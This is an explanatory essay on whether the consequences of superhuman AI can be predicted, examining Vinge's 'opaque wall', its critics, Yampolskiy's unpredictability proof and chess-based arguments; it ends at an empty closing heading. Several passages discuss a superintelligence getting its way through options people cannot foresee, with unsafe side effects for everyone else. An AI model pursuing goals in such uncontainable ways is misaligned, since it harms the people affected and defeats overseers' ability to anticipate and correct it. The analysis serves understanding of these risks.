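# Can the consequences of superhuman AI be predicted? Vinge's "opaque wall" and the replies to it

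## What did Vinge claim, and what would make the future unpredictable?

The technological singularity, as Vernor Vinge used the phrase, is the change that follows once people create an intelligence greater than their own. Vinge (1944–2024) wrote science fiction and, according to the SF Encyclopedia's *Vinge, Vernor* entry, was a professor of mathematics at San Diego State University until 2000. He thought people living before the change could not know what the world would be like after it. Several of his critics expect much the same change but dispute that it limits foresight in this way. Despite its mathematical name, the singularity does not require any quantity to become infinite. Speaking at a computing conference, Vinge (2005) described it as a step in progress different in kind from earlier ones, a place where the rules profoundly change.

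The term "singularity" goes back to the 1950s. In a 1958 tribute to his late colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology. Ulam wrote that this progress seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", past which human affairs in their familiar form could not continue. His recollection is only one sentence long, but it concerns the pace of change and does not mention superhuman intelligence.

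In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more probable than not that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. He wrote that the first one would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. But his argument doesn't show that the machines' design ability would improve faster than the design work got harder, which an explosion requires. The economist Robin Hanson raised this objection against Vinge in 1998, pointing out that computers had made engineers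 far more capable for decades without accelerating the rate at which chips improved. Good's argument also doesn't cover whether anyone could foresee what would happen after an ultraintelligent machine arrived.

Vinge (1993) wrote *The Coming Technological Singularity* for a NASA symposium held in March of that year. He named four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that wake up together with their users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He expected one of them to succeed within thirty years. Enthusiasts had been promising the same thing for the previous thirty, so he gave specific dates, writing that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

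Those dates rest largely on hardware. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop agreed with the roboticist Hans Moravec that computers would match the raw power of the brain in ten to forty years, or between 2002 and 2032. One minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the brain's power. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believe. If so, those computers might fall short by a factor of ten billion. If hardware doubles every eighteen months, the first gap closes in fifteen years and the second in about fifty, so the disagreement about neurons moves the date by about 35 years. In notes from 2003, printed with the essay in *Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 2013), he still found the range reasonable.

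### The wall in the essay and the wall in the quotations

The image of an "opaque wall" comes from Vinge's account of how awareness of the coming change spread from the 1960s to the 1980s. He suggests that perhaps writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to write specific stories about what technology may do, felt it first. He writes, "More and more, these writers felt an opaque wall across the future." They had once been able to set their fantasies millions of years ahead, but now their most diligent extrapolations ended in "the unknowable ... soon". Vinge kept the passage almost word for word in *Technological Singularity* (1993), a slightly changed version for the *Whole Earth Review*.

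Taken literally, Vinge's passage describes the experience of science fiction writers. A novelist has to work out characters, motives, a setting and a plot in some detail, while someone deciding whether to fund a laboratory can manage with far less. The writers could therefore be entirely right about their wall even if a good deal could still be known about the future in coarser terms. The word "soon" at the end of Vinge's sentence also matters. Hard science fiction always had an unknowable region, but it was millions of years away, and writers could accept that. Vinge's new claim is that the region is now so close that even interplanetary empires fall inside it.

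Still, Vinge did write "unknowable", and elsewhere in the essay he called the singularity a point where people must discard their models. But he went on using some models to predict the world afterwards. He expected it to have extremely high-bandwidth networks and minds able to exchange thoughts at rates far above speech, and to keep plenty of niches for machines of roughly human ability. He also told readers where to look for "our best guesses about the post-Singularity world", which makes sense only if some guesses are better than others.

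Vinge's critics quoted harsher wording. In 1998 Hanson invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea, as he describes in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*. Thirteen did, Vinge replied, and two weeks of open debate followed on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would transform the human condition. Brin, Broderick and colleagues (2013) reprinted comments by eight of the participants in *A critical discussion of Vinge's singularity concept*. In his own comment, Hanson attacked an "opaque wall" beyond which "things are completely unknowable", joining the two phrases as if they came from one text. The physicist Michael Nielsen opened his reply with the second phrase.

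That second phrase comes from Kelly (1995), *Singular Visionary*, an interview for *Wired* magazine, not from the essay. Elon University's archive of old predictions gives the same words and year. Kelly had asked what a singularity, the point where a mathematical function goes infinite, could mean for a culture. Vinge answered that in his "very narrow" vision, machines as smart as people would soon lead to smarter ones, which would end the human era. He said he used the name because "things are completely unknowable beyond that point". The critics quoted him correctly, but he was explaining a metaphor in conversation and gave no argument for the claim. A few lines later, Vinge suggested that the singularity might explain why astronomers find no other civilizations, since these may have become too weird to interact with. That is a claim about how minds behave after a singularity, which he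 could not have made if he had taken them to be completely unknowable.

Vinge had used strong wording well before 1995. By his own later account, he first used the term "Singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. In 1998 he also mentioned a remark from the audience at AAAI-82, that year's main American conference on AI, so the panel may well have been there. The first printed version is a short piece in the January 1983 issue of *Omni* magazine, which Vinge calls his "first in-print fling at the Singularity" in *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*. In the text, given in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compared the transition to the space-time at the centre of a black hole and wrote that "the world will pass far beyond our understanding". The piece already included his point about writers, that anyone who wanted to set a story more than a century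 ahead needed a nuclear war in between to hold progress back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

Vinge was inconsistent about how unpredictable the future would be. He told Blaschke, who interviewed him after he had left the university, that the later world would be "intrinsically unknowable to people on our side of the singularity". But the posts collected by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) show that he had earlier limited the claim to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past", and in 2005 he told an audience that the later world would be "intrinsically less knowable/predictable" than what followed earlier advances. He mostly made the absolute claim in interviews and in the magazine piece, and the comparative claim to other specialists. Critics of the absolute claim were therefore responding to something he had said. But the two claims need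 different evidence, because showing that the future has become *harder* to foresee does not show that nobody can foresee any of it.

### What would block the view

Vinge had more than one reason for expecting the future to be opaque, and he did not separate them. *An overview of models of technological singularity* (Sandberg, 2009) defines the "prediction horizon" as the idea that the future becomes impossible to predict from present knowledge because of rapid change or the emergence of superhuman intelligence, which are quite different causes.

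Vinge argued that animals solve new problems hardly faster than natural selection works, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can run "what if" trials in their heads. Machines would run such trials faster still, so developments that people had expected in a million years, if ever, might come within a century. If he was right, a remote future would arrive early, but speed alone would not make that future harder to foresee than it already was. Speed would, however, leave less time to correct forecasts, which people usually do as an event approaches and they can watch its early stages. In his 2003 notes, Vinge distinguished a "hard takeoff", in which the transition to superhuman control takes a few hundred hours, from a "soft takeoff" over decades or perhaps more than a century. A hard takeoff would give forecasters almost no early stages to watch, and Vinge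 thought it would be very difficult to plan for.

Vinge attributed the unpredictability to superhuman intelligence. Without it, he wrote in 1993, there would be only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbed, and he believed that von Neumann had been thinking of this sort of normal progress. His simplest argument, in his account of the 1982 panel (also reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction), was that the result would be "in some sense unknowable" because the creative impetus would no longer come from humans. He later distinguished *weak superhumanity*, a human-like mind that runs faster, from *strong superhumanity*, a mind better in kind. To show the difference, he asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed through a thousand years of doggy living, would ever arrive at a human insight. A weakly superhuman mind would again pose only the problem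 of speed. The case for a wall therefore depends on strong superhumanity, since only a strongly superhuman mind would have thoughts that a human could not reach with more time.

The essay's third reason for unpredictability is that our concepts may not suit such minds. Minds that can copy and merge parts of themselves, or expand and shrink their self-awareness to suit a problem, do not fit ideas such as "person". Vinge also thought that the classical frame of good and evil assumes separate minds with limited communication between them. A forecaster with plenty of evidence might therefore still fail because they lacked the right words. This worry is more interesting than the one about speed, but it is also limited, because someone with no good word for a merged mind may still be able to say how much energy it uses.

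### Three claims under one word

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 1998 comment, found at least three separate things that people meant by "the singularity", and gave them names. In substance they are:

1. *Verticality*: technological progress becomes extremely fast.
2. *Superintelligence*: minds appear that far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.
3. *Unpredictability*: people who live before the event cannot know what the world will be like after it.

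Vinge seemed to believe all three. Bostrom asked whether, if the first two came true and the third did not, we should say that there had been no singularity or that there had been one and Vinge had misdescribed it. As he said, the question is purely verbal, but people who answer it differently will misunderstand each other. Sandberg later counted nine meanings of "singularity" in the literature, and he credits Bostrom with seeing that they fall into these three main groups.

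None of the three brings the others with it. Verticality without superintelligence is easy to construct. Sandberg describes a growth model by the economist Michael Kremer in which technology advances in proportion to the number of people and to the technology already in hand, while population rises to whatever number technology can feed. Put together, these assumptions make the growth of the population L proportional to its square, dL/dt = cL². Starting from L₀, the solution is L(t) = L₀/(1 − cL₀t), which goes to infinity at the finite date t = 1/(cL₀). Nobody in the model is any cleverer than their ancestors. Nor is anything in it unpredictable, because the equation gives the population at every moment before that date. (Real population growth left the hyperbolic path in the 1970s, so the model, like others of its kind, stops applying before the infinite part.)

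Max More, a philosopher and another of the 1998 commentators, expected superintelligence without verticality. He predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity" because a superintelligence would need money, experiments and the cooperation of slower people and organizations. The third claim, unpredictability, can also hold without the other two. Alexander Chislenko, another commentator, argued that nobody has an adequate model of how technology and society develop together, and that for most people the point of unpredictability has already arrived. Bostrom accepted the first two claims for the sake of argument but was not at all sure that the third would hold.

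In the 1990s, Sandberg had classified the meanings of "singularity" differently, as the writer Damien Broderick reported in a 1998 comment. The first meaning is a *transcension*, in which people become something more than human by augmenting themselves or moving their minds into computers. The second is an *inflexion point*, where the curve of progress stops steepening and begins to level off. The third is the *prediction horizon*, or wall, the date after which present-day people cannot predict or understand much of what happens.

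The middle meaning, an inflexion point in growth, nearly reverses Vinge's claim. Sandberg gives the logistic equation X′ = r(K − X)X, where X is knowledge and K is the total there is to know. Growth is fastest at X = K/2, then slows as X approaches K. An observer who knew K could forecast the level of knowledge better after the inflexion than before it, even without being able to say what the knowledge would consist of. Transcension and the horizon are easier to confuse with each other, and Broderick warned that their resemblance is only a side effect of human ignorance. Transcension is a claim about what happens to people, while the horizon is a claim about what an observer at a given date can work out, so a fairly dull future could be unpredictable and a spectacular one predictable.

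### What counts as a prediction

The most useful definition of unpredictability in the 1998 exchange is Nielsen's. He took Vinge's "unknowable" to mean "unpredictable", and he understood predicting as assigning unequal probabilities to possible futures on the basis of evidence. Some things, such as tomorrow's sunrise, are nearly certain, but most predictions are about events that are not. Before the American presidential election of 1996, for example, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone could have given Clinton a very high probability on the evidence available.

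This makes the dispute measurable, at least in principle. Suppose there are eight possible futures and a forecaster has no reason to prefer any of them. Identifying the one that will happen takes three yes-or-no answers, since 2³ = 8, so the forecaster lacks 3 bits of information. If a physical law rules out four of the futures, the forecaster lacks only 2 bits. When the probabilities are unequal, the missing information is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the futures, and evidence can reduce it by a fraction of a bit without ruling out any future. For example, a forecaster who gives four of the futures 22.5 percent each and the other four 2.5 percent each lacks about 2.47 bits, roughly half a bit less than if all eight were equally likely.

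*Strong unpredictability*, Vinge's wall, is then the claim that nothing anyone can learn now justifies moving away from equal odds. *Partial predictability* is the claim that some of what we can learn does justify it, although much stays hidden. Hanson's word for this was "fog". Strong unpredictability is easier to refute, because a single well-founded reason to rule out an outcome is enough. Partial predictability can be true even if many attempts at prediction fail, as long as some succeed.

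The words "on the basis of evidence" matter, however, because anyone can assign unequal probabilities without it. One way to score a forecast is to divide the probability it gave to the future that came about by one in eight, the probability under equal odds, and take the logarithm to base 2. The forecaster above gains 0.85 bits if the truth lies among the four favoured futures and loses 2.32 bits otherwise. Forecasts of this kind have to favour the right four about 73 percent of the time to match equal odds on average, and below that they do worse. A forecaster who had ruled out four futures and turned out to be wrong would lose an unlimited number of bits. A believer in the wall can therefore reply to confident forecasters that opinions about a superhuman world feel informative but may score worse than equal odds.

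Two complications remain, and neither can be removed entirely. First, the list of eight may be incomplete. If the futures that matter most are ones nobody has thought of, then giving equal odds to the known ones already claims too much. One can add a ninth entry, "none of these", but the two sides disagree about how much probability it deserves. Second, a bit measures how far a list has shrunk, regardless of whether the change matters to anyone. Ruling out travel faster than light may remove half the futures on some list and leave the survival of humanity as uncertain as before. The wall is therefore a serious position only if it means that nothing *useful* can be known, and whether that is true may depend on which question a person wants answered.

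At least four such questions are often treated as one. One is when superintelligence will arrive. Vinge made an ordinary forecast about this, giving a date range and describing what would count against it. The signs of failure he listed included hardware progress levelling off and software projects becoming too complex for anyone to manage. He also half-jokingly proposed a law that the effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of hardware power, so that each thousandfold increase in power would bring the same fixed improvement.

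The second question is how fast change would follow, and Vinge forecast that too. Finney and colleagues record that in September 1998 he told the mailing list that a very hard takeoff was the most likely outcome and no singularity at all the second most likely. He called betting on it "really foolish", but a ranking of likelihoods is a prediction by Nielsen's definition. The third question is what would become physically possible, which depends on the laws of nature and not on who does the engineering. The last is what the new minds would do with those possibilities. Vinge wrote in 1993 that on this he had "only analogies to point to", chiefly the rise of humankind among the animals.

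An error on one of these questions does not necessarily affect the others. Good's machine did not arrive in the twentieth century, but that does not weaken his argument about machines designing machines. Likewise, predicting the right year would not show insight into what came afterwards. Some answers constrain others, since physical possibility limits what any mind can do, and a slow transition would give people time to revise their other expectations. But within the physical limits, the outcome depends on choices made by minds more capable than the forecaster's, and on this point Vinge's argument depends on his comparison with animals.

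## Can a less intelligent mind predict a more intelligent one?

Vinge first met this difficulty as a writer of fiction. His early story "Bookworm, Run!" is about a chimpanzee made intelligent by a link to a computer. He never wrote the "important" story, a sequel about the first human to get the same treatment. The encyclopedia entry *Vinge law* reprints a note from one of his story collections, in which he says he once tried something similar and sent it to the editor John W. Campbell. The rejection letter began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." Vinge concluded that writers should keep superhuman characters offstage, or show them as children or in disguise. He added that the character could also be senile, an option Campbell had missed.

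The entry also gives a general rule from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, that characters cannot be significantly smarter than their authors. To know how such a character would think, the author would have to be that smart too. Writers can cheat a little by planting early in the book the tool the hero will need later, by setting only puzzles the hero can solve, or by decreeing that a clever-looking plan works when many such plans fail in real life. The novelist Larry Niven observed that a character can solve in seconds a puzzle that took the author months, so weak superhumanity, which is only a matter of speed, is much easier to write than the strong kind. In *Vernor Vinge*, an interview in the science fiction magazine Lightspeed, Vinge said he got around the problem by setting novels in a galaxy where superhuman intelligence is impossible in some regions, which he called a magical assumption.

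The cheats work because the author controls the outcome. Anyone can write that a genius escaped from prison, but explaining how is harder. Forecasters don't control the outcome, so they can't use the cheats, but they may still find it easier to predict what a superior mind will bring about than how it will do so.

### The argument from the better player

The best argument for the wall is easiest to see in chess. In 1997, IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Vinge's Principle*, a page in the online encyclopedia Arbital, anyone who knew exactly where Deep Blue would move could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves. It follows that someone who can't play that well doesn't know the moves. Even Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its play by their own thinking, because they would then have been superhuman players themselves.

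The same argument applies outside chess. If someone could write down in advance every step that a superintelligence would take to design a drug or win an election, that person could take the same steps and get the same result. The argument assumes only that someone who can predict good moves can use the prediction to act just as well. It needs no theory of what intelligence is, and it doesn't assume that superior minds are strange.

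Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, turned this thought into a proof by contradiction. Roman Yampolskiy is a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, and his proof has four steps:

1. Suppose that a person can accurately predict the decisions of a superintelligence.
2. Then that person can make the same decisions as the superintelligence.
3. A person who can make the same decisions is as smart as the superintelligence.
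4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

Yampolskiy uses "unpredictability" to mean that people cannot "precisely and consistently" predict a system's specific actions, even if they know its final goals. Because of the word "consistently", the theorem implies only that a person will get at least one decision wrong. A forecaster who correctly predicted 99 of a superintelligence's next 100 decisions would not be a counterexample. The missed decision might be the one that mattered most, since a single move can decide a chess game, but the proof does not establish how many decisions a person will miss or how important they will be.

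Yampolskiy writes that unpredictability limits how well statistical prediction can work but does not prevent it from doing better than random. His theorem could therefore be true even if strong unpredictability is false. He then quotes Vinge's passage on the opaque wall as an early realization of the same idea, but a limit that allows better-than-random forecasts is what Hanson called fog.

### Does predicting a decision take the intelligence that produced it?

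The second and third steps of the proof rest on a premise that is often false. Suppose that a thief steals a grandmaster's notes for tomorrow's game. If the opponent plays as the notes expect, the thief can name the next fifteen moves without being any good at chess, but couldn't produce such moves in other positions. Similarly, someone who relays moves from a computer in the next room makes all the same decisions as the machine without being as smart as it is. The Arbital page allows for this by saying that the programmers cannot predict the moves "without machine aid".

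Forced moves are a different exception. If a king is in check and has only one legal reply, a beginner can predict the world champion's move with certainty. Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* accepts that the usual unpredictability may also fail across a whole domain, if it is simple and closed enough for people to know the best play already. In noughts and crosses, for example, a superintelligence that was trying not to lose could not surprise a careful ten-year-old who knew that was its goal.

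A club chess player who could never have found a brilliant sacrifice can often see, ten moves later, why it worked. So understanding a decision can take less intelligence than making it, and people who have understood a trick may be able to predict it the next time. This doesn't always hold. Yampolskiy quotes Arbital's notion of *strong cognitive uncontainability*, which describes an agent that can win by using options people didn't imagine, couldn't invent and wouldn't understand even if they glimpsed them in advance. Vinge's comparison of people with goldfish raises the question of whether superhuman minds would be like that.

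The proof holds only for a narrower claim, that a person cannot work out all of a superintelligence's decisions by unaided thought, from the situation alone, in a domain where the superintelligence is better than the person. The last condition is needed because a mind can be far better than people at nearly all tasks and still be no better at a few.

The restriction helps the critics of the wall less than it may seem to. A leaked plan, a copy of the machine and a record of its past tricks all come from the superior mind itself, so people who live before it exists have none of them. Finney (1998) told the Extropians list that people may be as ants to such minds and still predict some of what they do, "just as ants are able to do with humans". But ants live among humans, while someone trying to foresee a mind that nobody has built yet is more like an ant on an island that no human has visited.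 Of the three exceptions, only forced moves can be predicted that early, because predicting them depends on knowing the situation and not on information from the mind.

Yampolskiy supports his case with two general results about computation. Rice's theorem, from 1953, implies that no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will show a given non-trivial behaviour, such as producing a specific output. Stephen Wolfram's principle of computational irreducibility holds that the only way to find out what some programs will do is to run them. But both limits apply even to unintelligent programs, and they would bind a superintelligence as well as a person, so they don't show that a gap in intelligence is what prevents prediction. They also leave room for coarse forecasts. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld on cellular automata, grids of cells that change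 according to simple local rules. They found that some processes whose details can only be found by running them become predictable when described at a larger scale.

He also concludes that unpredictability will always make completely safe AI impossible, although people can still aim for *safer* AI because they can predict some things. The proof does not establish that completely safe AI is impossible. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its next move, but they could guarantee that it would be legal, because the program chose among legal moves. Such a guarantee covers every move the machine might make, so nobody needs to predict which one it will choose. It may well be impossible to write one for a machine that acts in the world, where nobody has a list of the safe moves, but showing this would require a separate argument.

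### Uncertain moves and a predictable result

In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) asked what it means to believe that Kasparov is a better chess player than "Mr. G", a grandmaster who is not in the running for world champion. His answer was that the belief is a prediction about the result of a game between them, not about the moves. A weak player trying to guess either man's next move can only pick the best move they can see, so they make the same guess for both. They still expect the game to end in a position that counts as a win for Kasparov. That forecast covers a vast number of positions, but it has content because a vast number of others would prove it wrong.

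He also gave the example of a friend driving you to the airport through a city you don't know. At each junction, you can't tell whether the car will turn left, turn right or go straight, but you are confident that it will reach the airport. You would make the same prediction if your friend lived on the other side of town and every turn were different.

Predicting how a process ends usually requires predicting its steps. Astronomers, for example, calculate precise planetary positions forward from where the planets are now. But you can predict that a friend will get you to the airport without knowing the route or even the starting point, though only if the friend wants you to catch the flight, can plan a route and knows the city well enough.

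One reader replied under the post that this was not strange. A thermostat set to 20°C makes a room's temperature predictable, although nobody can say when the heating will switch on, since that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The system adjusts its actions to produce the result, so an observer who knows the setting can predict the result without predicting the actions. This seems right, and it strengthens Yudkowsky's point by showing that the prediction doesn't depend on the observer's intelligence. An observer can forecast the temperature without being able to regulate it or knowing how the thermostat works, but does need to know the setting and that the heater is powerful enough for the room.

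Arbital later gave the name *Vingean uncertainty* to the state of mind of someone considering an agent smarter than themselves. As the agent gets smarter, the observer becomes less confident about its exact actions and more confident about where those actions will lead. The page explicitly rejects the strongest version of Vinge's claim, that people can know nothing about minds smarter than their own.

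The page uses a thought experiment to show that this uncertainty differs from the ordinary kind. Before each of Deep Blue's turns, an observer assigns a probability to every legal move. If there are twenty moves and the observer has no idea which one Deep Blue will choose, each gets 5 percent. A second machine, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random, using the observer's probabilities. On any given turn, the observer assigns the same probabilities to both machines' moves, but still expects to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

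An observer playing against Deep Blue should interpret a surprising move differently from one playing against RandomBlue, which picks moves at random using the probabilities the observer assigned to Deep Blue's moves. Suppose the observer gave a queen sacrifice a probability of 1 percent. If Deep Blue plays it, Deep Blue must have rated it above every alternative, including the moves the observer thought best. The sacrifice is then probably better than it looks, and the observer should expect to lose sooner. If RandomBlue plays it, the observer should be pleased, because the random choice has produced a blunder.

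The same probabilities for the moves can go with different expectations about the game because the observer cannot follow every line of play to its end. For an ideal reasoner who could, the probabilities of the moves would already determine the probability of the result. For everyone else, knowing that Deep Blue is trying to win, and is good at it, adds information that their guesses about single moves don't contain.

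Yampolskiy proposes to measure unpredictability by Bayesian surprise, the difference between an observer's beliefs before and after seeing something, and to estimate it as proportional to the gap in intelligence between the observer and the agent. RandomBlue is a problem for that estimate too, because it plays badly and its moves are still as hard to guess as Deep Blue's. Yampolskiy also quotes a passage from Arbital about an AI that is less competent than people overall but still unpredictable, because it searches among options that people find hard to handle. Being unable to guess what a system will do next is therefore poor evidence that the system is intelligent.

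### How much the result can be known

Chess has a standard way to put numbers on this. The Elo system gives each player a rating based on past results. If one player's rating is D points above another's, the stronger player's expected score per game, with a win counting 1 and a draw ½, is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

With a 400-point advantage, the expected score is 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. With 800 points, it is 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Each extra 400 points multiplies the odds by ten. The last column below uses the measure of missing information from the eight-futures example. For simplicity, it ignores draws and treats the expected score as the chance of winning.

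| Rating advantage | Expected score of the stronger player | Missing information about the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 bit |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.80 bits |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.44 bits |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.08 bits |

The moves are much harder to predict than the winner. Even if the weaker player could narrow each of the stronger player's moves to four candidates that seem equally likely, the chance of naming all forty moves in a game would be about one in a trillion trillion. Yet before the game, the same person can be nearly certain who will win. They don't even need to know how the pieces move, because the formula uses only the two ratings.

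This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a less intelligent observer can predict nothing about a more intelligent player. In chess, though, the forecast comes from a long record of games. Yampolskiy says of the developers of Deep Blue, of the quiz-playing program Watson and of AlphaZero, which taught itself Go, that all they could predict was that their system would try to win, "and win it did". But these systems are famous because they won. Deep Blue was also trying to win when it played Kasparov in February 1996, and it lost that match by four points to two. People who knew the goal knew which result to watch for, but they could judge how likely that result was only from evidence about the machine's strength.

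No superintelligence has a record of games, but the chess analogy doesn't need one, because the question about the wall is what we could expect if a superintelligence existed. We can therefore assume the strength that we would otherwise infer from a rating. We can then forecast that if such a mind wants some result, and the result is within its power, the result will probably come about. Both conditions are easy to check in chess but hard to check elsewhere.

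### What chess has and the open world lacks

The chess forecast depends on a known goal, fixed rules and an agreed measure of success. Of these, the known goal is the most serious one to lose when forecasting a superintelligence. Everyone knows that Deep Blue is meant to win at chess, but in most real cases, Yampolskiy writes, people may not know a system's goal precisely, or may know it only in a form as abstract as "make the world better". If you didn't know whether your friend was driving to the airport or the beach, you could trust their driving and still have very little idea where you would end up. If agents with very different goals would use similar means, as Arbital suggests, a forecaster might still be able to predict those means, but not the outcome.

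Knowing the machine's goal would not be enough either. In chess, people care only whether Deep Blue wins, so anyone who can predict the win has predicted what matters. Outside games, the result is rarely all that matters. Yampolskiy points out that there are infinitely many paths to any desirable state of the world, and he thinks most of them are unsafe and have bad side effects. The passenger who correctly predicts arrival at the airport also assumes that the friend won't drive along the pavement, and can assume this because the friend cares about pedestrians too. Side effects, like individual moves, are something a weaker mind can't predict, and they may be what people want to know about. I think this is the strongest argument left to defenders of the wall. They can grant that the machine will get what it wants and still object that the forecast leaves out most of what will happen to everyone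 else.

People know only some of the rules that would constrain a superintelligence acting in the world. Yudkowsky (2015), in *Cognitive uncontainability*, notes that a novice can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and upset the board, because its options in the wider world are few and well known. A superintelligence acting in the world would have no such list of options. It would still have to obey the laws of nature, including any that people don't know, and people can confidently rule out some moves in domains they understand well. Yampolskiy quotes the example that even an arbitrarily smart agent should not be able to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents. He also quotes the contrary argument that the tenth century could not have anticipated the options of the twentieth, even though the people in both were equally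 human. On that view, it would be odd if ours were the first generation to know the true laws of the universe. Surprises are more likely in human psychology than in chemistry, since psychology is complicated and people have often been surprised by how others exploited it.

When a goal is vague, people have no agreed measure of success. A chess forecast can be shown to be wrong because both players and the referee agree on what counts as a win. But if a machine's goal is to make the world better, two people who know that goal may look at the same result and disagree about whether the machine succeeded. The forecast "It will succeed" then rules out very little, so it lacks the information that Yudkowsky found in "Kasparov wins".

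Chess also gives both sides equal armies, and Elo's formula relies on that. The world champion with a lone king cannot beat a competent beginner who has a queen and two rooks. Intelligence cannot always overcome a bad starting position, so anyone who forecasts that a superintelligence will get its way needs to know what resources it begins with as well as how intelligent it is. The formula also predicts a clear favourite only when the players' ratings differ. It gives two players of equal rating an expected score of 0.5 each, however strong they are. If several superintelligences with different goals competed for the same thing, an observer could be sure that people would not outplay them without knowing which of them would win.

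## Would superhuman minds be beyond human understanding?

People can understand things they cannot predict, as Nielsen noted near the end of his 1998 comment. He was thinking of social, political and economic institutions, which twentieth-century science had found very hard to forecast. Similarly, meteorologists know a great deal about how storms form but can't say whether it will rain on a particular afternoon next month. Prediction is also possible without understanding. A dog that goes to the door at six every evening correctly predicts its owner's return without knowing what a job is. So even if people could forecast what a superhuman mind would bring about, they might not understand that mind, and Yampolskiy's proof about predicting decisions doesn't settle whether they could.

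The word "understand" is also ambiguous. It can mean knowing in general how a mind works, following one of its thoughts, or knowing what it is like to be that mind. Bostrom separated the last meaning from the others in 1998. Even if we knew that future minds would arrange matter to produce as much pleasure as possible, we couldn't imagine how their experiences would feel. He allowed that posthumans might in that sense be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish, but he didn't think this would stop people from usefully predicting much of what such minds did, or even how they thought. Similarly, a person blind from birth can master the physics of colour.

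### The goldfish and the fast dog

Vinge's analogy is that humans are to posthumans as goldfish are to humans. To contrast the change he expected with earlier technical progress, he liked to imagine bringing Mark Twain to the twenty-first century in a time machine. People could explain the modern world to Twain, and Vinge thought he would catch up in a day or two, but nobody could explain it to a goldfish. The analogy therefore wouldn't apply to a mind that knew vastly more than we do but could teach us.

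When humans facing superhuman minds are compared to animals, how little they would understand depends on the animal chosen. In one of the posts from Finney and colleagues, Vinge wrote that the change would very likely be about as large as the difference between a chimpanzee and a human, then added "or a goldfish" with a smiley. But chimpanzees can learn to use tools by watching others, and they recognize much of what the people around them are doing. If we were like chimpanzees in this comparison, we would understand some of what posthumans did but miss the point of most of it.

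Vinge used the thought experiment of a dog's mind running at very high speed to distinguish weak superhumanity from strong superhumanity. It shows that at least one real kind of mind has limits that extra speed wouldn't remove. A very fast dog still couldn't play chess or solve a differential equation, as More agreed. But the gap between dogs and humans is no evidence that a similar gap could exist between humans and some other mind, and whether one could remains open. The dog also has to discover everything for itself, with no tutor. To test human comprehension, one would have to ask whether a person with a thousand years and a superhuman tutor would eventually understand the idea. Several people who wrote in 1998 thought the answer was yes.

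### Minds that can take an explanation

Hanson objected that the goldfish analogy ranks all minds on a single scale and assumes that none can understand those far above it. He thought that understanding another mind depends mainly on whether you can think abstractly at all and on how much you know about minds in general. Goldfish seem incapable of abstract thought, so they can't understand any explanation. Humans have general language, and theories of language, logic and computation distinguish sharply between general systems, which can express a wide range of claims, and far more restricted ones. Hanson even thought that some very stupid computer programs could understand almost anything if people explained it in enough detail. CYC, a program that engineers had stocked with common-sense knowledge, needed less detail than most.

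The programs don't help Hanson's case much. A program that stores a sentence and draws conclusions from it by rule has in some sense taken in the content, but if that counts as understanding, then understanding isn't what Vinge thought people would lack. Hanson is more convincing when he speaks of the "general nature" of another mind. An engineer can explain how a chess program searches and scores positions without being able to say why it preferred a particular brilliant move. People might well understand a superintelligence at that level and still be unable to follow any of its better thoughts.

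There could also be a further threshold beyond abstraction. An animal without language can't guess what language makes possible, and people may be missing something comparable. Hanson accepted that the best account of future minds might need concepts that nobody has yet, but he saw little reason to think that people couldn't develop them, or learn them from someone who had. He cited quantum computers, which researchers had learned a great deal about within a few years of taking them seriously. This is weak evidence, because examples of what people have come to understand can only include ideas within their reach, whether or not other ideas lie beyond it.

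Hanson also argued that although an individual can handle only so much complexity, humanity as a whole has no such limit, since groups already understand things that no member does. On the mailing list, Damien Sullivan, another of the 1998 commentators, gave the examples of a Boeing 747 and Microsoft Excel, which supposedly no single person fully understands. In the collection from Finney and colleagues, he concluded that companies are already superintelligences of a kind. A chief executive is only human, but makes decisions based on more prior work than any human could do alone.

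A group can understand an airliner partly because its designers divided it into pieces that people can understand. A wing engineer needs to know the weight and thrust of the engines, but not the metallurgy of their turbine blades. A superhuman mind's ideas might not be divisible in this way. If understanding an idea requires holding ten thousand interacting details in mind at once, then ten thousand people who each know one detail will not include anyone who understands it. They might still be able to use the idea, as an airline uses its aircraft, and for many purposes that would be enough.

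### What universality leaves out

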